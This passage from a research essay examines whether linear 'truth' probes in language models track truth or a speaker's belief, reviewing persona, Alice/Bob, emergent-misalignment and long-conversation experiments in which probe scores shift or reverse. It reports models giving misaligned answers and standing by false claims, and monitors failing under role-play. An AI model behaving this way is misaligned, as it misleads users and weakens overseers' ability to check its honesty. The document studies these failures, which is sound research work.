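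*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that investigates how other models work and that found "belief heads" in the small Pythia models. As Pythia-1B trained, its ability to answer belief questions changed in step with the effect of disabling the corresponding heads. According to its title, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) finds that beliefs and facts share a place in the activations, and that the model separates them by controlling what goes there. A probe that reads such a place could behave like a truth feature in plain statements and like a belief feature when the prompt introduces a speaker. Its B would be high only in prompts that make the model retrieve the speaker's belief.

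### When the leaning is in the wording

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether methods for finding truth pick up other prominent features on newer models and a wider range of tasks. One experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

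The professor's answer cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its tense did so by less than 2. Cluster-Norm, a normalization method designed to reduce such interference, made little difference to CCS or PCA. Some of the drop could be a justified response to testimony. Either way, the researcher can change the professor's answer, so the speaker test should detect its influence.

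Another experiment used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each had one label for correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Although the researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct, the predictions of nearly every method agreed more with the statements' political leaning than with their correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions.

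The speaker test may not detect this kind of influence, because a political leaning can come from the wording of the claim. For example, the false claim "Most American family farms have to pay the death tax" sounds conservative whoever makes it, because opponents of the estate tax prefer to call it the "death tax". The table shows how three features would respond if a progressive speaker rejected the claim and a conservative speaker endorsed it.

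| What the feature tracks | Progressive speaker rejects it | Conservative speaker endorses it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the wording sounds conservative | 1 | 1 |
| Whether conservatives in general would believe it | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the current speaker believes it | 0 | 1 |

Only the feature for the current speaker's belief changes, so the other two have a B of 0.

As with popular belief, T can rule out features for political leaning only with the right mix of claims. On the PolitiFact statements, leaning and correctness are unrelated, so a feature for leaning would have a T near 0. But suppose 70% of the true claims in a test sound progressive and only 30% of the false ones do. A feature that gives 1 to progressive-sounding claims and 0 to the rest would have a T of 0.40, and its B would still be 0. A researcher can avoid this by including equal numbers of progressive-sounding and conservative-sounding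 claims among both the true claims and the false ones.

Rewording the claims can also help distinguish a truth feature from a feature for conservative wording. If a false claim says "estate tax" instead of "death tax", the truth feature should stay low, while the wording feature should fall. This won't necessarily expose a feature for what conservatives believe, because they may accept the claim in either form.

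Some political claims are value judgements with no correct answer, so they can't contribute to T. Canavan and colleagues mixed such claims with maths problems and tested several methods on Llama 3.1 70B. One method had the model label the examples, then relabel them several times with its previous labels in the prompt. It ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A candidate feature with the same leaning could have a B of 0 and a high T on the maths problems. To detect this leaning, a researcher could add value judgements from both political sides and check whether the candidate consistently scores one side higher.

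## Evidence on whether truth features stay fixed

The speaker test also assumes that the truth feature keeps its value when the speaker changes. If it changed as much as a belief feature does, the test would reject both. Several teams have changed the persona or the surrounding text and then measured the scores of a truth probe. The scores barely changed in some experiments, but in others they reversed, so that false answers scored higher than true ones.

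### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions. Each of the resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For example, Bob places any city east of Greenwich in the Northern Hemisphere, so he gets Sydney wrong. In arithmetic, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

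The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. A probe could therefore have learned to track either the correct answer or the model's answer. The researchers then applied the same probes to Bob's prompts, where these two answers differ.

The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. The paper reports its success as the share it recovered of a gap in AUROC, a ranking score that is 0.5 by chance. The gap runs from 0.53, roughly how well Bob's answers match the facts, to 0.89, which a probe reached in Alice's prompts with correct labels. The best probe recovered 89% of this gap, for an AUROC of about 0.85. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75% and reached 0.79.

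The probe mostly kept tracking the right answer while the model gave Bob's. This worked best in the middle layers, while in later layers some probes followed the output. Perhaps the model works out the answer first and applies Bob's rule afterwards. The paper had listed a similar hypothesis, that the model has one central representation in every context and adjusts it to fit the character. That representation could represent the truth, but it could also represent the view of some typical persona.

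Some prompts are worded as questions about Bob's beliefs, such as "Does Bob think that Sydney is in the Northern hemisphere?" The literal answer is yes, because Bob does think so. Yet the best probe recovered 91% of the gap on the hemisphere questions, so it tracked the city's location rather than the literal answer. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to treat "Does Bob think" as a cue for which kind of answer to give.

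CCS recovered 66% of the gap. It rarely followed the model's output, but it was less accurate even on Alice's prompts. Training it on all the prompts, including Bob's, reduced its recovery on Bob's hard questions from 54% to 15%, so mixing the speakers did not lead this label-free method to the answer they had in common.

Bob is also an easy case, because his errors follow simple rules and a small change to the weights was enough to add them. A character with a distinct worldview might affect the middle layers too.

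### When earlier sentences change the score

Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant premises can shift a probe's output about as much as relevant ones. They also tested the effect of denying a premise in the prompt. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the premises are that New York is in the Northern Hemisphere and that December is winter there. The premises are labeled either correct or incorrect, and a proposed answer follows. This resembles a speaker test with an unnamed speaker.

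The table shows the average probabilities from a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained the probe on the same kind of text without premises.

| Proposed answer | Prompt calls the premises correct | Prompt calls the premises incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Wrong | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Difference | 0.54 | 0.18 |

Denying the premises removed two-thirds of the difference between the probe's estimates for right and wrong answers. Estimates based only on general knowledge would not have changed, because New York is in the Northern Hemisphere regardless of the prompt. Estimates based on the prompt's claims would have changed a lot. The probe's estimates changed by an amount in between.

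Neither kind of estimate can explain the result on a second dataset, which contains descriptions of pictures that the model cannot see. "Four children are playing in some water" supports the claim "The children are wet", and calling the description incorrect should make the claim less likely. But the same type of probe gave supported claims an average of 0.67 when the prompt called the description correct and 0.71 when the prompt called it incorrect. The probe seems to have responded to the overlap in content rather than to the denial. Probes trained with premises present did better, with averages of 0.90 and 0.81 in the same two cases.

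Two further findings affect the speaker test. On Llama-2-7B, the researchers found no layer where a probe ignored the premises and still beat chance. They also found that, after further training to follow instructions, OLMo-7B's later layers depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. This suggests that the instruction-trained version tends to accept what the prompt asserts. If so, believer sensitivity (B) may be higher in chat assistants than in the models they are built from.

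### Darwin and the aether

The historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* have their own views, and the models learned about them in ordinary training. The experiment used the 15 characters and the statement categories described earlier, on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. It mainly tested whether a falsehood Darwin would have endorsed, such as the one about the aether, scores higher when the model plays Darwin.

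The cleanest comparison is on Qwen, where the team scored every method with the original probe on the calibrated scale. The gap in the table is the approximate B for falsehoods introduced earlier. It compares falsehoods the character would endorse with matched falsehoods the character would reject.

| How the model got the persona | Gap on Qwen 3 8B | Characters with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
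| System prompt | 0.033 | 9 of 15 |
| 32 biographical facts | 0.033 | 12 of 15 |
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.089 | 14 of 15 |
| Character training | 0.050 | 14 of 15 |

All four gaps are less than a tenth of the distance between clear falsehoods and clear truths. A probe with a B this low would pass most reasonable thresholds.

For Llama, the paper gives corresponding gaps of 0.46 for biographical facts, 0.56 for character training, 0.86 for the system prompt and 0.93 for fine-tuning. These appear to be raw probe scores, whose scale is arbitrary, so they can't be compared with the calibrated figures. The Qwen result for biographical facts, for example, is 0.033 when calibrated and 1.18 in the raw tables, at the same layer. The 0.93 doesn't show that Darwin's falsehoods moved almost all the way to "true" relative to the others, as it would on the calibrated scale. The Llama gaps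 are still good evidence that endorsement has some effect, since nearly every character shows it.

Adopting a character lowered the raw scores of both groups, but it lowered the scores of the endorsed falsehoods less.

### When training moves the feature

Sturgeon and colleagues compared persona fine-tuning, character training and training that produces emergent misalignment, all on Llama. Character training is a longer procedure than persona fine-tuning and also teaches the character's outlook. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, in this case bad medical advice, behaves badly on unrelated topics too. The misaligned model has no named persona, but it gave misaligned answers in 6% of trials on open-ended questions.

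| Training | What the number measures | Calibrated result | Cosine between old and new truth directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Rise for falsehoods the character would endorse | +0.05 | 0.82 |
| Character training | Rise for endorsed falsehoods minus rise for matched rejected ones | +0.124 at layer 30, +0.201 at layer 56 | 0.40 |
| Emergent misalignment | Rise for falsehoods that deny atrocities or praise those responsible | +0.28 | 0.58 |

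The results in this table come from probes retrained on each model. The three rows measure different things, so +0.124 does not mean that character training had two and a half times the effect of fine-tuning. The effects do differ, however, since persona fine-tuning had almost no effect at layer 56 when measured in the same way as character training. The layer 30 figure deserves less weight because the original probe was at chance on chat-formatted text at that depth.

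Even after persona fine-tuning, falsehoods the character endorsed scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths the character accepted. Fine-tuning had raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05, so outdated science evidently scores higher than the plain falsehoods used for calibration, whoever is speaking.

Emergent misalignment mainly affected certain topics, with rises of 0.29 for denials of atrocities, 0.16 for conspiracy theories and 0.01 for simple facts such as capital cities. With 7,049 examples each, emergent misalignment raised its falsehoods by 0.44, while training on the character of Ada Lovelace raised hers by 0.17, so the difference wasn't just due to more training data.

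The last column gives the cosine between the truth directions before and after training. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine of 0.58 for emergent misalignment corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees, and the 0.40 for character training corresponds to about 66 degrees.

Because of this rotation, the result for character training depends heavily on which probe is used. All three figures below are for the same trained models at layer 56.

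| Probe used after character training | Gap on Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|
| Original direction and original scale | 0.04 |
| Retrained direction and new scale | 0.20 |
| Original direction with a new scale | 0.39 |

With a threshold of 0.15, the first probe would pass and the other two would fail. The difference between 0.04 and 0.39 comes only from the scale. This suggests that clear truths and clear falsehoods were much closer together along the original direction after training, perhaps a tenth as far apart as before. The original probe's B would then be low for the same reason as Candidate 3's in the worked example. Measuring the truth separation, T, again after training would show this.

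For emergent misalignment, the rise was larger with the original probe and scale than with the retrained probe (0.48 against 0.29 for denials of atrocities), so retraining can't have created that shift.

Character training also seems to have lowered the scores of modern truths that the character's era rejected. On the retrained probe, their scores fell by 0.146 relative to those of truths the era accepted. Averaging this with the 0.201 for falsehoods gives a B of about 0.17. The original probe didn't confirm the fall, but the trained models' answers were consistent with it, as they denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model did.

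### Conversations that reverse a probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes without any training. They mostly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025. They asked yes/no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Their measure is a margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, added up over all the questions:

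$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{right}}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{wrong}})\big]$$

Here $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's raw score for answer $a$ to question $q$. A negative margin means that the wrong answers scored higher overall.

In their first experiment, the user told the model it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The prompt included two examples. The margin on basic science questions then turned negative. The prompt contained no evidence about the science, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, so the researchers suspected that the probe was tracking which answer was appropriate in the context.

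They therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labeling the factually correct answer as true. This probe had to ignore the game to fit its training data. They then tested it on two conversations. One was a published discussion of whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The researchers inserted both conversations as though Gemma had written them, although it had not.

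The new probe reversed too, scoring wrong answers higher than right ones on questions about the topic of each conversation. It still separated right from wrong answers to general science questions. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions. A similar reversal occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

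The chakra result is more convincing than the qualia result, because nobody can be sure of the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). Either way, a probe that the researchers trained to withstand one manipulation failed under another. A candidate with a low B across 15 tour guides and astronauts could also fail when the model has spent a whole conversation in character.

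A belief feature that follows the speaker would also have worked on general science, since someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. The probe's success there therefore doesn't show whether it tracks truth or the speaker's beliefs. The informative questions are those on which the role and the facts disagree. On these, the margin compares truths the role rejects with falsehoods it endorses. This is T − B in the earlier notation, so a negative margin means that B is larger than T.

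Other versions of the experiment suggest that the model's role causes the change. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the scores swung back and forth as it switched sides. Stories had much less effect than conversations. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilization inside the Sun, the scores for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model had somewhat more effect.

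The shift partly reversed when the researchers added a turn to the chakra conversation in which the user says that it was an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin moved back towards the right answers but did not become positive.

The reversal seems to strengthen with model size, at least among Gemma models. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Qwen3 14B showed a reversal on opposite day, but its answers to the other questions were too unreliable for the remaining tests.

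CCS had the same problem. Of 100 training runs, 70 produced a probe with at least 90% accuracy on general questions in an otherwise empty prompt. After a long conversation, many of these probes fell below chance even on general questions. This fits poorly with the Bob experiment, where CCS was unusually resistant to following the model's output.

### Why do the persona studies disagree?

A system prompt that makes the model play Darwin hardly moves a truth probe, but a conversation about chakras reverses one. The most obvious difference is what the model has already said. The Darwin prompt describes his era, style and knowledge, and the probe is then tested on a statement about the aether that the model has never asserted. By the end of the chakra conversation, the context contains several turns in which the model appears to have made the same kind of claim that the probe is tested on.

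The studies also differ in their models, their probes and where they read the activations. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues put the answer in the model's turn. This difference is unlikely to fully explain why the results differ, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they moved the statement to the model's turn. A better test would have the model defend the aether as Darwin for several turns, and read its activations on the same statement before and after.

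Until someone does this, the contrast is a further reason to test quoted speakers and personas separately. A low B with "A tour guide considers the next statement true" doesn't show that the probe will still work after the model has answered questions as the guide for an hour. A probe that fails in long role-plays could still be useful for checking claims that a document attributes to different people.

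### Two readings of a shift

Suppose a probe gives "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" a score of 0.1. The score rises to 0.8 when the model plays a tour guide who insists that the wall is visible. The probe may be wrong because it tracks the answer that suits the current role, which matched the truth in all its training examples. In that case, the model's estimate of whether the statement is true could still be low and be represented elsewhere in the activations. Alternatively, the probe may be right, and the model's estimate may have changed.

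The score alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. If the probe was wrong, rejecting it is correct, but if the estimate changed, the speaker test has rejected the truth feature.

Sturgeon and colleagues point out that a model that contradicts itself in different contexts may have adopted different beliefs rather than lied. Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, think the reversals they observed reflect the role the model is playing and doubt that its knowledge has changed. Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish a change in belief from a change in role.

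Opposite day gave no reason to change the estimate, so the first reading fits that case better. The argument about consciousness is a subtler case. By the later turns, the context contains the arguments for both sides, and each new turn adds only a little. An estimate based on those arguments might drift as they accumulate, but it shouldn't swing back and forth every time the model changes sides.

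A researcher can also train a new probe in the changed context, using correct labels, to test whether the model still represents the right answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* did this for Bob's prompts. On hard questions the new probe's AUROC was 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's prompts, so playing Bob hadn't erased the answer. The same check would be informative for the chakra questions, but it would need many more questions than a single conversation usually provides. Even if the new probe found the standard answer, the model could have retained it without relying on it, just as people who change their religion can still recite the old doctrine.

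If the model's estimate has changed and it now treats the aether as real, its answers to questions about light that the conversation never mentioned should change too. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by having each trained model assert a false claim, then either replying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." or asking a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
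|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model playing Darwin withdrew the claim about the aether but stayed in the role, explaining that he was no physicist. This looks like acting, which is consistent with the small change in probe scores. The other two kinds of training seem more likely to have changed the model's estimate of what is true. But the models with emergent misalignment also stood by false claims about plain facts, whose probe scores had barely changed, so some of that 56% must reflect a general tendency to stand by claims.

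Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of a premise in Llama-2-13B towards "false" along a probe's direction. This lowered the probability of a claim that followed from the premise by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of a claim that contradicted it. So this direction plays some part in the model's inferences from earlier sentences, and at least some of the movement in their probes probably came from the model updating on the earlier text.

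Lampinen and colleagues got a more mixed result when they pushed the activations in the direction associated with answering "Yes", just before the model answered. With no earlier conversation, this made "Yes" more likely on the chakra questions, as expected, but after the chakra conversation it made "No" more likely. The direction's function had apparently changed, which favors the view that a fixed probe can go wrong as the context changes. However, their main experiments used a different direction, and the consciousness conversation produced no such reversal.

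A retrained probe can follow a truth direction that training has rotated, but it can also pick up the topic of the character's beliefs. To check for this, Sturgeon and colleagues removed the direction that separates endorsed from rejected falsehoods and measured the effect of character training again. They found that 61% of the effect remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen. Much of the effect therefore wasn't due to that direction, though a single direction may not capture everything about a topic.

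### Setting a threshold that something can pass

Even irrelevant text moves many probes, so a researcher who requires a B near zero in every condition may reject every candidate. The best truth probe available might have a B of 0.2. Rejecting it would be reasonable if the researcher wants to certify a probe as safe to rely on, but not if they want to find the candidate closest to the truth.

It would help to compare B with the shift that irrelevant text causes. If endorsement moves a candidate by 0.20 and a neutral sentence of the same length moves it by 0.18, the candidate is sensitive to context in general, and training the probe on more varied contexts may fix that. If the neutral sentence moves it by only 0.02, the speaker's belief probably has its own effect.

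*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* suggests another possible remedy. Its probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better between most datasets when they used only three directions along which a set of personas differed. The experiments used two small Llama models and didn't include a truth probe. Keeping the directions that distinguish personas could also make a truth probe follow the speaker more closely, so anyone who tries this should measure B before and after.

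Averaging B over claims can hide a failure. If only one claim in ten concerns the topic of the role-play, a B of 0.90 on that topic and 0 elsewhere averages to 0.09. Researchers should report a separate B for the claims most relevant to the role.

The opposite-day experiment also shows that the second round of testing needs more than new speakers. The researcher should reserve at least one whole kind of manipulation for that round. For example, they could choose among the candidates using quoted speakers and system prompts, and use long conversations only to test the chosen one.

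## Why the idealized informed human passes the test

The speaker test can select a belief feature even if the model behaves exactly as the test assumes, with features for the speaker's belief changing with the speaker and the truth feature staying the same. This can happen because some beliefs belong to people other than the speaker. What most people think about the Great Wall stays the same when an astronaut replaces the tour guide as the speaker. So does the belief of an idealized informed human, an imagined person who has all the evidence humans could gather and reasons carefully from it. Unlike popular belief, this person's belief is also correct about everything that people can check.

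### The argument step by step

1. Believer sensitivity, B, compares a candidate's score for a claim when the speaker endorses it with its score for the same claim when the speaker rejects it.
2. A speaker-following belief feature depends on both the claim and the speaker. Replacing the guide with the astronaut changes one of its inputs, so its score changes and B is high.
3. A fixed-believer feature depends on the claim alone, so we can write it as $g(c)$. Its average over the speakers who endorse $c$ is $g(c)$, and so is its average over the speakers who reject $c$. Therefore $B = \operatorname{mean}_c[g(c) - g(c)] = 0$.
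4. The idealized informed human is a fixed believer, because a tour guide's opinion of the Wall doesn't alter the evidence that humans could gather about it.
5. Truth separation, T, uses claims whose truth people have already established. The idealized human is right about all of them, so this feature's T matches that of the truth feature.

Adding speakers doesn't help, since step 3 holds for any number of them.

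In a real model, B is unlikely to be exactly 0, because the feature can only represent the model's estimate of what the idealized human would conclude. If the model is unsure about a claim, a reliable speaker's endorsement is also evidence about that conclusion. In the earlier calculation, endorsement by a speaker who is right 90% of the time raised the truth estimate from 0.50 to 0.90. If the idealized human would get the claim right, the endorsement should raise the model's estimate of what that human would believe by the same amount. Testimony therefore justifies the same shift in the truth feature and the idealized-human feature, so a researcher can't separate them by subtracting that shift or by using less reliable speakers.

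The table adds the idealized human and popular belief to the worked example with the tour guide and the astronaut. We assume that most people are wrong about lightning and the Great Wall but right about boiling water and the capital of Australia.

| | Truth, endorsed | Truth, rejected | Falsehood, endorsed | Falsehood, rejected | T | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth feature (Candidate 1) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
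| Idealized informed human | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Popular belief | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are identical because people have settled all four questions. Comparing the scores claim by claim wouldn't distinguish the two features either, since they agree on each claim under each speaker.

Popular belief has the same group averages as Candidate 3, the feature that gave 0.50 whenever the speaker had an opinion, but its individual scores differ. It gives 0 to the claim about lightning and 1 to the claim about boiling water, which average to 0.50. Publishing only the group averages would hide this difference.

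### Which candidates survive

The next table shows what should happen to several candidates when a researcher changes who asserts the claim, which character the model plays, or whom it addresses. "Survives" means the change does not affect the candidate's score. The last column applies to candidates that survive all three changes.

| What the candidate tracks | Change who asserts it | Change the character | Change the audience | Do known misconceptions remove it? |
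|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of the person quoted | Removed | Survives | Survives | Not needed |
| Belief of the character the model plays | Survives | Removed | Survives | Not needed |
| Belief of the listener | Survives | Survives | Removed | Not needed |
| Popular belief | Survives | Survives | Survives | Yes |
| Belief of Lord Kelvin, who appears in none of the prompts | Survives | Survives | Survives | Only if the claims include his mistakes |
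| Belief of today's experts | Survives | Survives | Survives | No |
| Belief of the idealized informed human | Survives | Survives | Survives | No |
| Truth | Survives | Survives | Survives | No |

Each of the first three candidates survives two of the changes, which is why a researcher has to compute B separately for all three.

Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, is an example of an individual outside the experiment. A researcher could rule out a feature that tracks his beliefs by quoting him, assigning him random opinions and computing a separate B for him. A claim about the Earth's age would also count against the feature, because Kelvin believed the Earth was less than 100 million years old. A model may have learned the views of thousands of people, too many to quote, but most people hold enough mistaken beliefs that a varied set of claims will lower the T of features that track their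 beliefs.

A fixed believer could also be nonhuman. Farquhar and colleagues expect advanced models to simulate other highly capable systems, including some that hold almost the same beliefs as the model. A feature that tracks the beliefs of one of these systems would pass the test for the same reason.

### What known misconceptions can remove

Most people who believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon have never checked. Others have, so a researcher can label the claim false and use it to lower the T of a popular-belief feature. But this makes the test depend on trusted labels. Researchers therefore have to choose a truth feature using questions that people have answered, even though they want it mainly for questions that people cannot answer.

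A label rules out only the believers who get the claim wrong. The claim about the Great Wall rules out the general public, and the claim about the aether rules out the experts of Darwin's day. To rule out today's experts, a researcher would need a claim they get wrong and a correct label for it, and usually nobody can supply that label. The idealized human is even harder to rule out, because this person is wrong only where the best possible human investigation would fail.

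Mistaken labels don't help distinguish the truth feature from a feature that tracks what an idealized informed human would believe. This human has the evidence that would correct the labels, so both features will disagree with them.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, by Joshi, Rando and colleagues, calls text truthful if it is consistent with facts that most domain experts agree on. This is a sensible way to get labels, but a probe that matches these labels perfectly has, by definition, matched expert opinion.

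### Could some change of speaker move it?

The speaker test does work if "informed" means informed by the standards of the character's own time. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used prompts that told the model what its character could and could not know. A model playing Darwin in 1882 asserts natural selection but denies any knowledge of DNA. A feature might track what the best-informed person of the character's time would believe. With Darwin as the character, the feature would be high for claims that the aether exists, and the person it tracks would have no basis for a view on DNA. With a 1950s physicist as the character, it would be low for the same aether claims. Its B on those claims would be high, so the test would remove it.

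Changing the speaker only exposes a feature for what the best-informed person of the time believes if the speakers come from different periods and the evidence on some of the claims changed between those periods. The tour guide and the astronaut are both modern, so switching between them leaves that feature unchanged. Including a few historical characters is an easy way to detect it.

If "informed" means having all human evidence, including evidence from after the character's death, changing the character's era doesn't change what the idealized human believes. That person knows that physicists abandoned the aether, whether the model is playing Darwin or a modern physicist. In these experiments, prompting a model to play a historical character changed its answers but had little effect on its internal representation of truth. This suggests that the truth probe wasn't tracking what the best-informed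 people of the character's time believed, though it could still have been tracking what the best-informed people believe today. Sturgeon and colleagues raise a related doubt in a footnote, where they acknowledge that the probes may track a statement's coherence or how likely it is to appear, rather than belief, and those properties needn't depend on the speaker either.

The feature might instead track an idealized version of the current speaker, such as what this particular guide would conclude from all the evidence. If the evidence settles the question, the idealized guide and the idealized astronaut will agree, and B will be near 0. They might disagree where the answer depends on their starting assumptions, such as whether miracles ever happen. The test could then detect the feature, but only on claims that researchers are unlikely to agree on how to label.

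A researcher could also make the idealized human the speaker. The prompt might say that a person who has all the evidence and never makes a mistake considers the next statement true, and then present the claim that the Wall is visible from the Moon. If the model treats this description as true, the feature for that person's belief should rise. A sound truth estimate should rise too, because testimony from somebody who is never wrong is conclusive. If the model treats the description as absurd, neither should change. Quoting Lord Kelvin works because he can be wrong, whereas the idealized human can't be wrong about checkable claims.

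### Changing the conditions removes only what varies

If two candidates give the same score to every claim under every speaker in an experiment, no statistic computed from those scores can distinguish them. Statisticians found a similar limit when they tried to identify causes by looking for relationships that stay the same under different conditions.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a target variable, other variables that might predict it, and data from several environments, such as different experiments. If an experiment disturbs other variables but not the target itself, the relationship between the target and its direct causes should stay the same. In one example, biologists disabled genes one at a time. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells. But at any given level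 of activity in another gene, YPL273W, the activity of YMR321C did not differ significantly between the two, so YPL273W was a plausible cause.

Their method tries every set of variables and accepts those whose relationship with the target shows no significant change between environments. Several sets may pass, including some that contain no causes. The method therefore reports only the variables that all the accepted sets have in common:

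$$\hat{S}(\mathcal{E}) = \bigcap_{S\ \text{accepted in}\ \mathcal{E}} S$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the collection of environments. If the tests have a 5% error rate and the true causes satisfy the assumptions, the result includes no false causes at least 95% of the time. More environments can rule out more sets. With only one environment, there are no differences between environments to test, so even the set with no variables passes and the method identifies no causes.

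In the speaker test, the speakers are the environments, the label is the target and the candidates are the variables. The criteria differ slightly: Peters and colleagues require a stable relationship with the target, while B requires a stable score for each claim. A speaker-following feature fails both, because a high value goes with true claims when the speaker is reliable and with false ones when the speaker is usually wrong. The truth feature and the feature for the idealized human each have the same relationship with the label under every speaker, so each would pass on its own. The method of Peters and colleagues reports only variables shared by every set that passes, and these two sets share none, so it would report neither feature. That is reasonable, since a researcher who finds one candidate with a high T and a low B and calls it the truth feature is claiming more than the evidence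 supports.

Arjovsky and colleagues extended this approach to features that a neural network learns for itself, in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Their method looks for a way of representing the input, $\Phi$, such that a single classifier $\beta$ is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(\Phi,\beta) \quad \text{subject to}\quad \beta \in \arg\min_{\beta'} R^e(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{for every}\ e$$

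The term $R^e$ measures the classifier's error in environment $e$. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the main guarantee covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments this takes. They divide the data's features into invariant ones, whose relationship with the label never changes, and environmental ones, whose relationship with it can. The environmental features have $d_e$ dimensions, and the researcher has $E$ environments with unlimited data from each. If everything is linear and $E > d_e$, the method recovers a predictor that uses only the invariant features. If $E \le d_e$, the predictor relies partly on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only environmental features can have a lower training error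 than the best invariant predictor.

This applies to anyone training a probe to be accurate and consistent across speakers, rather than testing an existing probe. By this count, 15 speakers are enough for at most 14 dimensions of speaker-related variation. Nobody knows how many dimensions a model uses for speakers' opinions, expertise and tone. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) describes a method that needs fewer environments (here, speakers) when the data has more classes. With 14 unwanted dimensions and the two classes of a truth label, its formula gives $\lceil 14/2 \rceil + 1 = 8$ environments instead of 15.

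Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a worse result for the nonlinear case. A predictor can look almost perfect in training and still have nearly zero accuracy in a new environment where the relationship between the environmental features and the label reverses. The probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained to withstand "opposite day" failed in much the same way when the conversation turned to chakras.

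More speakers would reduce these risks but would not remove the idealized human, whose belief is an invariant feature by definition. The best invariant predictor would even use this feature, because Rosenfeld and colleagues define that predictor as one that uses *all* the invariant features. It weights each by $2\mu/\sigma^2$, where $\pm\mu$ is the feature's average on true and false claims and $\sigma^2$ is its variance around that average. Suppose that the truth feature and the idealized-human feature both have $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, with independent noise, so each gets a weight of 2. The claims that matter most here are those on which the two features disagree. If the first is $+1$ and the second is $-1$, and half of all claims are true, the log odds are $2 - 2 = 0$ and the predictor gives a probability of 0.5. In a real model, the two features would agree on almost all the training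 claims, so the data would hardly determine how to divide the weight between them.

The same definition helps explain why steadiness alone is not enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that a representation with no information technically counts as invariant under the original definition. Such a representation corresponds to Candidate 3 in the worked example, and only T could rule that candidate out.

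### Do models have such a feature?

The rival is harmless if no model represents it. There appears to be no direct evidence that any model does, but research on how models learn to separate true text from false text gives some reason to expect that they represent something similar.

The truthful-persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues starts from the fact that no source in the training text is right about everything. A health agency may be reliable about vaccines, and a newspaper about elections. To form a general notion of truth, a model has to group sources that are reliable in different fields, which it can do if they share a feature such as a formal style. This group is the truthful persona. A combination of the best human sources in every field is quite close to an idealized informed human, although it is limited to evidence that people have written down.

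The researchers tested this on Alpaca, a small model from 2023, with questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. A probe that read only the question predicted better than chance whether the model's answer would be truthful. They then fine-tuned the model on either truthful or untruthful answers and tested it on 164 questions about unrelated facts.

| Fine-tuning | Truthful answers, automated judge | Truthful answers, human judges |
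|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| Truthful answers | 74% | 58% |
| Untruthful answers | 10% | 7% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% |

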